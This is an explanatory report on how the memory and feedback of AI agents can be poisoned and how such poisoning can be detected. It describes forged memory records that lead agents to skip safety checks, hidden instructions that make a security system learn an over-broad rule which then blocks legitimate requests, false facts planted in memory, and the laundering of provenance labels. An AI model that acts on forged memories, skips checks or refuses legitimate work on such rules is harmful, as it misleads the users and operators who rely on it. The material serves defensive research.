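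In further tests, after the scope attack, DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved properly on 99% of questions within the lesson's original setting but only 27% outside it. When it learned from the full pool of experiences instead of the attacker's selection, proper behaviour rose from 29% to 96%. An operator who keeps the discarded experiences could therefore use them to correct a bad lesson.

An order that nobody chose can also lead to bad behaviour. The model behaved properly 42% of the time after the harmful sequence and 78% of the time after random ones, which still left it misbehaving on 22% of these questions.

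Pan and colleagues tested five defences on the same model. The best reduced the average attack success rate only from 59% to 51%, almost entirely by protecting against harmful ordering. A keyword filter made no difference.

### Forged records of past reasoning

An over-broad security rule makes an agent refuse too much, but false records of its own past reasoning can make it skip a safety check. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this attack called FARMA. The attacker plants records stating, for example, that the agent has already validated data from a particular hospital source. Further records cite the earlier ones as precedent, so skipping the check looks like established practice.

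FARMA requires more access than the attack on SED because the attacker must be able to write to the agent's memory, perhaps through a compromised plugin. The attacker can also label the entries as the agent's own.

The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of task, model and defence. Without a defence specific to this attack, FARMA succeeded every time on the hospital task with all three models. With GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in 52% of trials on question answering and 48% on shopping, where the agent could also see competing evidence. An existing defence that removes unusual memories had little effect, because the forged entries had become the majority.

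Karamchandani and colleagues also built SENTINEL, a filter that checks for signs of forgery such as stock phrases and references to more past runs than the memory contains. It cut attack success to 0% on the hospital and shopping tasks and to 6% on question answering, and it rejected none of 326 genuine entries. But in a preliminary test, it gave little protection against an attacker who knew the patterns it checks for and reworded the entries.

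*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) confirmed this weakness in a follow-up. Reworded entries fooled GPT-4o in 295 of 300 trials without a defence and in all 300 with the paper's reproduction of SENTINEL. That reproduction also blocked 33% to 50% of legitimate decisions to skip a repeated check. The figure depends heavily on wording, because the test deliberately included genuine notes that read like an audit log, but it shows that the earlier result of no false positives may not carry over to agents that write in that style.

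In Rahman and Kim's alternative, trusted software keeps a protected log of the safety checks that the agent actually ran. The agent may skip a check only if the log contains it, regardless of what its memory contains. None of the forged entries succeeded in 1,440 trials, and the system blocked no legitimate decisions. However, it protects only the decisions that an operator connects to it. It also wouldn't prevent SED's over-broad rule, because the event behind that rule really happened.

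### Testing a rule before adopting it

Noor and Jiang tested a check that runs before SED saves a rule. It resembles Reject On Negative Impact, the spam-filter defence that measures how a message would affect the filter before the filter learns from it.

1. A model writes eight legitimate requests similar to the attacker's action, such as adding one colleague or inviting several people.
2. The check looks for an exception for requests that come from the user, and asks a model whether the rule would block any of the eight.
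3. If the rule is too broad, a model rewrites it, up to twice.
4. SED saves the new version if it is narrow enough and still detects the original attack. If no version passes, SED saves the narrowest one that detects the attack.

They compared this with a simpler remedy, which shows the model a similar honest request when it writes the rule. The idea comes from *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose defence pairs each description of what to block with a description of what to allow. The table gives success on legitimate tasks after the attack. The gpt-oss figures cover only the two tasks that model could do reliably beforehand.

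| Remedy | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 44% |
| One honest example | 82% | 72% |
| Test on generated requests | 88% | 60% |

Both remedies helped, and hidden instructions still failed in every attempt. Neither remedy was clearly better overall. With generated requests, nobody has to choose an example. They also worked better for adding several people at once, which Nemotron did in eight of ten runs with generated requests and three of ten with the other remedy.

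Eight requests are a small test, because a rule that blocks one legitimate request in 20 would still let all eight through about 66% of the time. Even with a well-written rule, the agent sometimes refused a legitimate request that merely resembled the attack. A stronger test would have the agent attempt honest tasks with the new rule in place.

Wang and colleagues tested two other ways to check a lesson. When the agent first searched for a wider range of cases, attack success fell from 59% to 37% on maths, from 52% to 27% on medical questions and from 72% to 46% on tasks with tools. Having several agents debate the lesson reduced these rates further, to 29%, 21% and 31%.

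### Expiry dates and human approval

Deleting old rules would limit how long a bad one could do harm. The 28-day limit that GitHub sets on unused Copilot memories may restart whenever Copilot validates and uses an entry. If SED worked this way, an over-broad rule that was used for every invitation might never expire. A fixed end date would avoid this, but it would also remove useful protection, and an attacker could repeat the attack once a month. None of the experiments on SED, FARMA or MemForm tested expiry dates, and neither did GitHub's experiment with planted memories, which tested whether agents check facts against code.

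Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces dreaming, a process that looks for patterns in an agent's past sessions and updates its memory. Developers can review the changes before they take effect or let dreaming make them automatically. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a log shows which session produced a memory, and developers can restore an earlier version. That would help an operator trace and undo a bad lesson after someone noticed it.

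The announcements don't include figures on how often reviewers catch bad lessons. An over-broad security rule could be hard to spot, because it would appear just after a real attack and seem sensible. When Noor and Jiang tested their check, ten of the 25 rules that SED proposed were too broad. Reviewers would probably judge such rules better if they had a list of the honest requests each rule would block.

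## What counts as exploitation

In 2019, Uber and Lyft drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, raised their own fares by all switching off their apps, waiting a minute or two for prices to rise, and switching them on again. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* says this happened several times a night in a car park that held 120 to 150 drivers. According to *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019), one driver told the station that they timed it for five minutes before a plane landed. The surge was usually $10 or $12 and sometimes reached $19.

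Lyft said it took allegations of fraud seriously and could remove drivers for it. Uber said it didn't permit the practice. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, said drivers were working together within the companies' terms because their pay had fallen for years. Two years earlier, *Uber Drivers Hacking the System to Cause Surge Pricing* (Schneier, 2017) had called this kind of tactic hacking and noted that passengers had long had tricks for avoiding surges.

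The provisional definition of exploitation, which requires the use of a system's learning or memory, only partly fits this case. The drivers acted deliberately, and the companies and passengers would not have accepted the result. But the price rose because few drivers were available, and nothing in the reports suggests that the system learned anything. The definition is also too broad, because any influence counts as exploitation if the operator objects to it. Better tests are whether someone misled the system and whether other people are harmed.

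### How a small group can steer a learner

Groups can also influence systems that do learn. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a job platform that trains a classifier to tag freelancers' résumés with skills. Members of a group all add the same rare mark, such as an unusual dash, to their résumés and attach the same label, such as "web developer". After training, the classifier tends to give that label to any résumé with the mark.

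Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extend the theory to several groups. For a single group, and a platform that picks the best possible classifier for its data, their result simplifies to

S ≥ 1 − ξ × Δ × (1 − α) / α.

S is the chance that a randomly chosen person who adds the mark gets the label the group wants. α is the group's share of the training data, and ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the mark. Δ measures how much less common the group's desired label is than the most common label among those résumés.

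Suppose the group supplies 0.5% of the data and one ordinary résumé in 1,000 has the mark. Of those, 70% have the most common label and 20% have the wanted one, so Δ is 0.5. The group's success rate is then at least

1 − 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.995 / 0.005 = 90%.

If one ordinary résumé in 100 had the mark, the guarantee would drop to 0.5%. A rare mark works well because there is little honest data to contradict it, which is also why false votes work best on an obscure subject. A second group can also interfere. If it were the same size and used the same mark for a different label, neither group would have any guarantee under the formula for several groups.

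In an experiment, Hardt and colleagues altered some of the 25,000 résumés used to train a small language model. When they added a small dash after every 20 words and changed the label, they could control the model's predictions by altering fewer than 125 résumés. When they changed only the text, they had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, and even then they couldn't reliably make that label the model's top prediction.

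Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because people are legitimately pursuing their own interests on a platform whose goals differ from theirs. They also acknowledge that the methods are closely related to data poisoning. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise describes fake-profile attacks as technically closest to its own work on collective action in recommender systems.

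It is hard to defend against organised fraud without also weakening organised protest. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) finds that differential privacy makes it harder for a group to steer a model. This training method caps the influence of each example and adds random noise so that the model reveals little about any individual. A platform that adopted it for privacy reasons would therefore weaken both protest and fraud.

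### Breaking the operator's rules

Security frameworks are mostly written from the operator's point of view. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks partly by what they damage. It lists data poisoning under both availability and integrity (whether a system's output can be trusted). *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security partly as protection from "unauthorized use" and lists manipulating feedback loops among attackers' goals. It also describes the software-security group OWASP's list of top risks for AI agents, which includes memory poisoning.

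There is a good case for making the operator's authorisation the test, because the operator runs the system and has to answer for its failures. It can also publish its rules in advance, so users know what is forbidden and nobody has to guess users' motives.

However, nearly all the manipulation in the earlier cases used access that the operator had given to everyone. MITRE's *Memory*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, points out that users control an assistant's memory through normal conversation, which allows an adversary to add entries. Authorisation therefore has to cover purpose as well as access, and rules about purpose are much harder to write. Drive United and Lyft, for example, disagreed about whether the airport drivers had broken any rules.

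Operators can also write bad rules. If a company banned users from downvoting answers that praised its own products, a user who downvoted them anyway would be giving honest feedback. Conversely, if the maker of an assistant sold companies the right to plant "trusted source" notes in users' memories, the assistant would mislead its users even though the operator had authorised every note.

### Gaming and real improvement

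Research on strategic classification examines how people try to get better decisions from a system by changing the information it uses. Researchers often distinguish gaming from improvement. Paying off a debt is improvement because it makes a borrower safer to lend to, while moving the debt to where the lender can't see it is gaming because it only makes the borrower look safer.

The distinction explains what an operator loses when people manipulate ratings. A restaurant can raise its score by cooking better food or by buying reviews, but if enough restaurants buy reviews, the score no longer helps anyone choose where to eat.

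Some gaming is harmless, however. If only experienced web developers add the mark to their résumés, it doesn't improve their skills, but it helps the classifier recognise skills they already have. The distinction between gaming and real improvement is also of little use for many of the memory attacks. Someone who plants a false patient record in a hospital agent's memory isn't trying to look better to the agent, so there is no real improvement to compare the attack with.

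### Honest and dishonest feedback

Economists who design voting rules and auctions ask whether people can gain by misreporting what they want. By that standard, exploiting an adaptive system would mean giving it feedback that doesn't reflect the user's real judgement.

This protects honest dissent, which the operator's rules may not protect. *Sync or Sink* (2025) cites a report about Taylor Swift fans who shared tips on how to make her old *Fearless* album disappear when she released a new version. If they did this by playing the new recording and skipping the old one, they coordinated, and the owner of the old recording may have lost money, but they were honest with the recommender about what they preferred.

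People also misreport their preferences for innocent reasons. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* mentions research on people who try to influence their own recommendations. Someone might enjoy a celebrity gossip video but skip it to avoid being shown more like it. Skipping it hides what they would like to watch now, but it harms nobody and may better reflect what they want in the long run.

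A more serious problem is that many attacks don't involve the attacker's preferences. In the attack on SpamBayes, the recipients supplied the labels, and the labels were correct. A company that hides an instruction behind a "Summarize with AI" button sincerely wants assistants to recommend it, but it creates the false impression that the user asked for this. Dishonesty is still a useful test, but it has to include misleading a system about facts, who is speaking, or how many people hold an opinion.

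### Harm to other people

Another approach is to count manipulation as exploitation when it harms other people, since that harm is the main reason to care about manipulation. People would still be free to tell their own assistant nonsense if nobody else is affected. The airport case would count because the drivers created a shortage that made passengers pay up to $19 more.

But legitimate actions can hurt people in the same way. An honest bad review can do a restaurant as much harm as a fake one. On 8 May 2019, Uber and Lyft drivers around the world turned off their apps for part or all of the day to protest about pay and conditions. Passengers presumably had fewer cars to choose from and may have paid more. The strikers said openly what they were doing and really had stopped working, whereas the airport drivers were ready to work throughout and made the app register a shortage that ended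 once the price had risen.

It can also be hard to establish whether anyone has been harmed. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists Microsoft's findings about "Summarize with AI" links as an incident in which harm has already occurred. Its explanation, labeled as AI-generated, is that Microsoft tracked real attempts, although Microsoft didn't measure their effects. Waiting for proof of harm would mean ignoring manipulation that is probably working, but counting every attempt as harm would treat a link that did nothing like one that misled thousands of people. It is simpler to call unsuccessful manipulation "attempted exploitation."

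### Resisting an unfair system

Supporters of collective action argue that it matters who has power, since a platform writes the rules, sees all the data and sets the pay, and one worker can do little about it. Mohlmann and Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, studied how Uber drivers regain some control, including by gaming the system. According to the University of Warwick, the researchers interviewed drivers in London and New York and analysed 1,012 posts from an online forum, where they found drivers organising mass switch-offs. Drivers didn't know how Uber allocated jobs or calculated bonuses, and could only email the company when something went wrong. At Reagan National Airport, drivers complained that Uber took 35% to 40% of the fare. Lyft replied that most of its drivers earned an average of $20 an hour.

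Manipulation can make a system fairer. In the theory of Hardt and colleagues, a group can train a classifier to ignore a feature such as a sensitive demographic characteristic. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) reports that a small group of users can improve a model's accuracy and fairness by coordinating changes to their inputs, even if the operator never retrains it.

Almost anyone can claim to be resisting unfair treatment. A spammer may think Gmail's filter is unfair, and a small company may feel that AI assistants unfairly favour its famous rivals. Even when the complaint is justified, resisting may harm someone who isn't responsible, such as a passenger who had no say in what Uber pays its drivers.

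Fairness is more useful for judging whether exploitation is justified than for deciding whether it took place. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) compares makeup that fools a facial-recognition camera with marks on a stop sign that fool a driverless car. The two tricks work in technically similar ways, but many people would accept the makeup as a way to protect privacy, while hardly anyone would accept the altered sign.

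### What "coercive" and "abusive" add

"Coercion" is a useful word for manipulation on such a scale that honest users can no longer correct it. A manipulator can do this with fake accounts, or with one account that repeats the same claim until it fills much of the memory, as could happen in the attack on the hospital agent. This use of the word differs from its normal meaning, which is forcing a person to do something, often with threats. Threats have no obvious equivalent in a spam filter's training data.

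The manipulator needs a majority only on the targeted subject. If a product has 20 honest ratings, 21 fake accounts can outnumber them, even on a site with a million users.

Coercion in this sense makes exploitation worse because it takes away other people's influence over a system they share, but exploitation doesn't require it. A single hidden instruction was enough to teach the security system SED to block legitimate invitations. An overwhelming majority also doesn't prove wrongdoing, since a large group of honest users can outweigh a small one.

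Mass downvoting counts as exploitation when it misrepresents how many people took part. When a thousand people each downvote an answer, the operator gets accurate information about their opinions, but one person using a thousand accounts can produce the same total and mislead the operator about how many people disliked the answer.

Real groups also have to persuade people to join. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, joining is worthwhile only if

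S > c / (1 − γ),

where S is the group's success, c is the cost of joining, and γ is the share of the benefit that people get without joining. If the cost is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, people have a reason to join only once the group's success is above 0.4. Someone with fake accounts has to pay for the accounts but doesn't have to convince anybody.

"Abuse" can also mean mistreatment of the AI itself. Many of the people who talked to Tay were abusive in the everyday sense. Whether insulting an AI system wrongs it depends on whether it has feelings or interests, which is a separate moral question. Rudeness is also different from exploitation, since a user can insult a chatbot for hours without changing what it learns, or poison the shared memory of a hospital's AI system with polite questions.

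### What the law covers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, exceeding authorised access, and intentionally causing damage without authorisation by sending information. It isn't clear how the Act applies to someone who misleads an AI system through an ordinary button or text box.

Calo and colleagues imagine a start-up that asks internet users to rate examples of behaviour as risky or cautious, then uses the ratings to train a credit-scoring model. Some teenagers submit thousands of pictures of skateboarders and rate them all as cautious. One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and defaults. A court might decide that the teenagers had planted a hidden flaw in the model, or that they had only used the system as the start-up intended.

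Past cases point in different directions:

- In *United States v. Kane*, a player discovered that pressing buttons in a certain order made an electronic poker machine pay out. The court didn't treat this as hacking, because the player hadn't bypassed any security.
- In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the court found a violation after the defendant kept sending automated messages despite a formal demand to stop. A direct warning may therefore carry more legal weight than published terms.
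- In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union*, a union organised a flood of calls and emails to a company. The court held that reducing the company's ability to use its systems could count as damage. This is the closest of the three to coercion by volume.

Calo and colleagues wrote before the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The court ruled that people exceed their authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. That makes this part of the Act a poor fit for most of the manipulation described here. The Act's separate ban on causing damage might still apply. Laws against fraud or false advertising may suit commercial cases better.

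The same uncertainty affects people who test AI systems for weaknesses. The Act has no exemption for research, and Schneier warns in *Adversarial Machine Learning and the CFAA* that studying the security of a live system may violate the Act.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to criminalise illegal access to computers, interference with data, and interference with systems. Chang and colleagues argue that hijacking an AI system's goals counts as all three. But the Convention defines illegal access as access "without right", so a court would still have to decide what an ordinary user has a right to do.

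Providers can enforce their own terms without going to court, as Lyft threatened to do by removing drivers. Most users are more likely to lose their account than to be prosecuted. But because a provider doesn't have to prove its case to a judge, it can also punish an honest protest.

The EU AI Act places duties on the companies that provide AI. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour, with measures against data poisoning where appropriate. Those that keep learning after release must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation. But a user with an ordinary account may not count as an unauthorised third party, and many consumer chatbots and shopping sites aren't high-risk systems under the Act. In the United States, Calo and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission could treat it as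 unfair to sell AI that is too easy to trick. Such duties would give companies a reason to protect their users even when it is unclear whether the person who misled the system broke any law.

### A revised definition

Exploitation means deliberately using misleading input to change what an adaptive system learns or remembers, at the expense of people who haven't agreed to it.

Input can mislead a system about facts, a user's judgement, who is speaking, or how many people are involved. Input can also be true but selected to give a false picture, like the real spam that poisoned SpamBayes. The operator may be among those harmed, for example if it has to pay for extra computing, but an operator's dislike of honest feedback doesn't count as harm. The false memories GitHub planted don't count as exploitation, because GitHub was testing its own system.

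The table applies the tests and the revised definition to the main cases. Several cases were experiments, so their rows describe what would happen if someone did the same thing to a real service without permission. A dash means the test has little relevance to the case.

| Case | Breaks operator's rules | Gaming | Misreports a preference | Costs others | Resists unfair treatment | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
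| Telling Tay to repeat abuse | Probably | – | – | Yes | No | No, if Tay learned nothing |
| False safety labels for a chatbot | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spam stuffed with ordinary words | Yes | – | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| False "not spam" reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fake accounts that rate products or films | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Upvotes for a dictated falsehood | Probably | – | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
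| Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Honest votes that made GPT-4o flatter people | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary reactions to Composer | No | Only by the model | No | Possibly | No | No |
| False patient records in shared memory | Yes | – | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Summarize with AI" links that plant a preference | Probably | Yes | Yes, the visitor's | Probably | No | Yes, or attempted |
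| False background in one's own assistant | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hidden instruction that leads to an over-broad rule | Yes | – | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Forged records of past safety checks | Yes | – | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Airport drivers' switch-offs | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Unclear |
| Shared mark on résumés | Depends on the terms | Yes | – | Possibly | Possibly | Unclear |
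| Fans' honest campaign against an old album | Depends on the terms | No | No | Possibly | Disputed | No |

The airport drivers meet every part of the definition except the one about learning. If Uber or Lyft later used data from those nights to train a model that forecasts prices or demand, the false shortages could affect fares long afterward. The drivers would then have poisoned the model, but probably not deliberately, because they wanted a higher fare that evening.

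The résumé case depends on who adds the mark. Applicants who use it to claim skills they lack mislead the platform and harm better-qualified rivals. If only qualified people use it, the platform's assessment of them is accurate, but equally qualified people who don't know about the mark may lose work.

True information about a user's background is also hard to classify when an assistant remembers it. A nurse who mentions their job so that the assistant will answer questions about dangerous doses hasn't misled it. If the same nurse plans to poison someone, every stored fact is still true, but the nurse has deceived the assistant by leaving out the plan.

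Selective honesty is the hardest case to classify. A restaurant that asks only its happiest customers to post ratings collects real opinions, but the average overstates how satisfied its customers are. Under a strict reading of the definition, this is exploitation if other restaurants lose customers as a result. Many businesses do something similar, and most people would probably call it marketing unless the restaurant also paid for the ratings or stopped unhappy customers from leaving their own.

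## How manipulation could be detected, and what limits detection

An operator can look for manipulation at five points: the user's account, the feedback event, the write to memory, the retrieval from memory, and the system's later behaviour. Checks at each point miss some attacks. In an experiment published in August 2026, plain false statements made up 1.2% of an assistant's memory and cut its accuracy from 85% to 30%. A filter that checked every statement before it entered memory refused none of the false ones.

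| Where to look | What to log | What to look for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Age, type of login, network address, amount of input | One account or linked group with unusual influence | A single damaging entry; a victim's own account |
| Feedback event | Vote, response, model version, time | Sudden shifts within a group, regular timing, high ratings for unsafe answers | Slow campaigns; correct labels on misleading material |
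| Memory write | Author, channel, original source, previous version | Hidden instructions, conflicts with older entries | Plausible falsehoods |
| Retrieval | Entries loaded, their rank, similarity and source | An entry that appears in unrelated tasks, a jump in outside material | False entries that match only the question they target |
| Changed behaviour | Tools called, their order, entries used, result | Departures from a fixed baseline | Rare triggers; changes nobody thought to test for |

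### The account, and the problem of rare attackers

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are attackers. A detector that catches 95% of attackers (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of honest users (its false positive rate) would flag 95 attackers and 9,999 honest users. Fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts would belong to an attacker.

Attackers would make up half of the flagged accounts only if the false positive rate fell to about one honest user in 10,500. Confirming a rate that low would take a test on more than 30,000 honest users with no false alarms. The test of Reject On Negative Impact, the spam-filter defence, included only 120 ordinary messages.

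A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates, it would reduce the flagged group to about 90 attackers and 100 honest users. But both checks may flag an honest user with unusual tastes. If the second check flagged 20% of the honest users flagged by the first, about 2,000 honest users would remain flagged instead of 100.

Searching is more effective where attackers are common. If 100 of 500 new accounts promoting the same obscure product are fake, the original detector would flag 95 of the fakes and only four honest users.

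An operator can also keep a running score for each account, as Meta's researchers did to filter trolls. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tests a version for agents that write to a shared memory. Each agent's trust score is α / (α + β), where α grows with good behaviour and β with bad. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write to the memory. In simulations of 200 operations, honest agents ended at about 0.95 and an agent that planted false memories throughout ended at 0.05. An agent that behaved well for the first 100 operations and then turned hostile ended at 0.25.

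That last agent could do a lot of damage before the system blocked it. Suppose α starts at 2 and β at 1, each good write adds 1 to α, and each bad write adds 3 to β. After 100 good writes, the agent could make about 80 bad ones before its trust score fell below 0.3. The score falls only if something else recognises the writes as bad.

Account records are of little use when an attack comes through the victim's own account. For example, a malicious "Summarize with AI" link adds an entry to the AI system's memory from the account of the honest person who clicked it.

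### Shifts in feedback within groups

In their February 2026 paper on system-level threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues recommend logging each rating with its time, how often the user submits ratings, and how firmly the user's identity is established. They suggest looking for ratings that arrive at fixed intervals and for sudden changes within one region or range of internet addresses, such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings for a single tool. This is a position paper and does not measure how well these signals work.

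Looking at small groups of users can reveal a campaign that doesn't show up in the overall figures. Suppose an AI travel agent receives 200,000 ratings a week, 40% of them five stars, and 100 fake accounts in one region each add a five-star rating. The overall five-star share rises to 40.03%, a change too small to notice. If that region normally supplies 2,000 ratings, its share rises from 40% to 42.9%, which would happen by chance only about once in 250 weeks.

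However, an operator that tracked 10,000 groups of this size would see about 40 rises that large every week by chance alone. Events that involve no manipulation, such as a price cut or an organised protest, would add more. Staff can use the alarm to decide where to look, but they would still need other evidence before discarding anyone's votes.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend comparing ratings with safety scores. If unsafe answers receive unusually high ratings, or if user satisfaction and rule-breaking rise together, someone may be training the system to ignore its rules. But honest users also dislike refusals and enjoy flattery, as the GPT-4o update showed, so a link between high ratings and unsafe answers would be more suspicious if it changed suddenly among new accounts.

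None of these signals would catch the attack on SpamBayes, where honest recipients correctly reported the attacker's messages as spam.

### Filters that read memory before it is saved

A check when the system writes to memory can stop a false entry before it affects anything. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tests such checks with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless examples. The attacks are in web pages, emails and other material that an agent reads while working. Some contain obvious signals, such as a command to remember something. Others look like ordinary information, such as a network guide that describes re-entering a password on an outside website as standard procedure.

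The table shows the performance of four filters designed to catch hidden instructions. The researchers retrained or adapted three of them to catch memory attacks.

| Filter | All attacks caught | Obvious attacks caught | Ordinary-looking attacks caught | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48% | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 29% | 11% | 53% |
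| CommandSans | 52% | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61% | 73% | 43% | 9% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 84% | 43% | 1% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 62% | 74% | 42% | 3% |

PromptArmor caught the most attacks with few false alarms, but missed more than half of those that looked ordinary. Retraining PIGuard improved detection of these attacks but produced about 16 times as many false alarms.

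Attack success also depends on the agent's design. The benchmark's "attack success rate" counts entries that reach memory, whether or not they affect a later session. With the same language model, this rate averaged 34% for the agent OpenClaw and 67% for the agent HERMES. About 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 43% of those on HERMES both reached memory and affected a later session. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when it runs a search.

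MPBench leaves out shared memory and attackers who act as users, so its results don't cover attacks like MINJA.

### Utility Under Attack

An entry can be even harder to catch if it contains only a wrong fact. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this on Aegis, his own company's memory system. He used LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is somewhere in about 50 past conversations.

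For each of 120 questions, a language model invented a false answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it as fact, reusing words from the question. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, but the false entries put the number at 15. The 360 false entries made up about 1.2% of the memory. They contained no instructions, and nobody refined them to make them more effective.

Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, or from 102 correct answers to 36. The system loaded 15 entries per question. On average, three were false, and a false entry ranked first every time.

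Aegis screens every entry before saving it, and it refused none of the 360. The screening works reasonably well on the attacks it was designed for. With a language model as its last stage, it caught 83% of hidden instructions in one test and flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences chosen to look suspicious. The paper's abstract reports the 83% alongside a false positive rate of 1.5%, but that rate comes from a simpler version that had no language model and caught 62%. All of the simpler version's catches came from a component that looks for passwords and other secrets.

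### Why text alone can't reveal a falsehood

Suppose two assistants are each about to save the sentence "You have 15 playlists", which is true for one user and false for the other. A filter that checks only the sentence has to make the same decision both times, so it will either block a true memory or admit a false one. A more capable filter would have the same problem, because the information it needs isn't in the text.

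A filter can do better if it has something to compare the entry with. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal by the security company Forcepoint to hold a new entry that contradicts an existing one until the user confirms it. The system would also give each entry a risk score, which would rise if the entry mentioned an unfamiliar company or used phrases such as "from now on".

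Checking for contradictions could catch the false number of playlists if the real number were already in memory, but it couldn't show which number is right. The check might also flag many true updates, because people's circumstances change. LongMemEval devotes 78 of its 500 questions to facts that a user later updated, and many of those updates might be flagged. The check would miss a false entry that is the first on its subject, because memory would hold nothing to compare it with.

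### Ranking memories by where they came from

An operator can also monitor which entries the system loads. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording each entry's source and rank, and looking for documents that keep appearing in unrelated users' sessions. They also suggest an alert if much of the loaded material, say 80%, suddenly comes from new or unverified sources. These checks would probably miss Karunanidhi's false entries, each of which was relevant to only one question.

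Aegis goes further and uses provenance to rank the entries. Leaving out terms that don't affect the comparison, the score is

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust.

Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for material from an untrusted channel, such as a web page. The weights w_s and w_t set the importance of similarity and trust. An untrusted entry outranks a trusted one if its advantage in similarity is greater than

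0.7 × w_t / w_s.

The product shipped with w_t at 0.15 and w_s at 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.175. The false entries were labeled untrusted, but their wording gave them an advantage of about 0.32, so they ranked first for 87% of questions. Accuracy was 0.317, statistically no different from the 0.300 without provenance ranking.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the margin to 0.544. The table shows the effect on a genuine entry with a similarity of 0.50 and a false one with a similarity of 0.82.

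| Setting | Margin | Genuine entry's score | False entry's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As shipped | 0.175 | 0.405 | 0.492 |
| Strengthened | 0.544 | 0.470 | 0.369 |

The strengthened ranking raised accuracy to 0.475, but this was far below 0.850. False entries still made up 8.8% of what the model read.

The new weights also exclude useful material, because a trusted entry with a similarity above 0.46 ranks above any untrusted entry, even one that matches the question perfectly. In a large memory, enough trusted entries can exceed that similarity to fill all 15 places.

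Two further tests measured the downside of the strengthened ranking. In the first, harmless material labeled untrusted made up about 19% of the memory, alongside the false entries. The ranking raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. The test favored the ranking because none of the harmless untrusted material contained an answer, so removing it also removed distractions.

The second test had no false entries, but the exchanges that contained the answers carried the untrusted label. None of those exchanges ranked in the top 15, so accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.042, or from 103 correct answers to five. The model almost always replied that it didn't know. The defence caused this availability failure. A real assistant could fail the same way if its only record of a changed flight time were an email from the airline.

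The second test is an extreme case, because most assistants get some of their information directly from the user. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so an assistant that relied on untrusted material for 10% of its answers would lose about 10% of them.

He concludes that no weight works for this type of score, and proposes limiting how many of the loaded entries can come from untrusted sources. He hasn't tested such a limit. The false entries took only three of the 15 places, so a limit of three would have let them all in. A limit of one would have kept out two of them, but it could also exclude useful evidence when an answer depends on several outside documents.

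The experiment measured only two settings, with one memory system and one embedding model, so it doesn't rule out a better compromise under other conditions. Its results are more credible because they are unfavourable to the author's own product. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) also found that usefulness and risk rise and fall together at retrieval across 11 models.

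### How untrusted material gets a trusted label

Ranking by provenance depends on accurate labels. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways to launder a label, which means making untrusted material appear trusted:

- The agent summarises a stranger's web page, and the system treats the summary as the agent's own note.
- A trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied.
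- The attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that it appears to have independent support.

Louck tested eight models on actions such as making payments, changing settings and sending data. The table shows how often the attacker's action went ahead, with each type of defence represented by simple rules.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
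| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Record of which entries derive from which | 0% | 47% |
| Louck's design | 0% | 0% |

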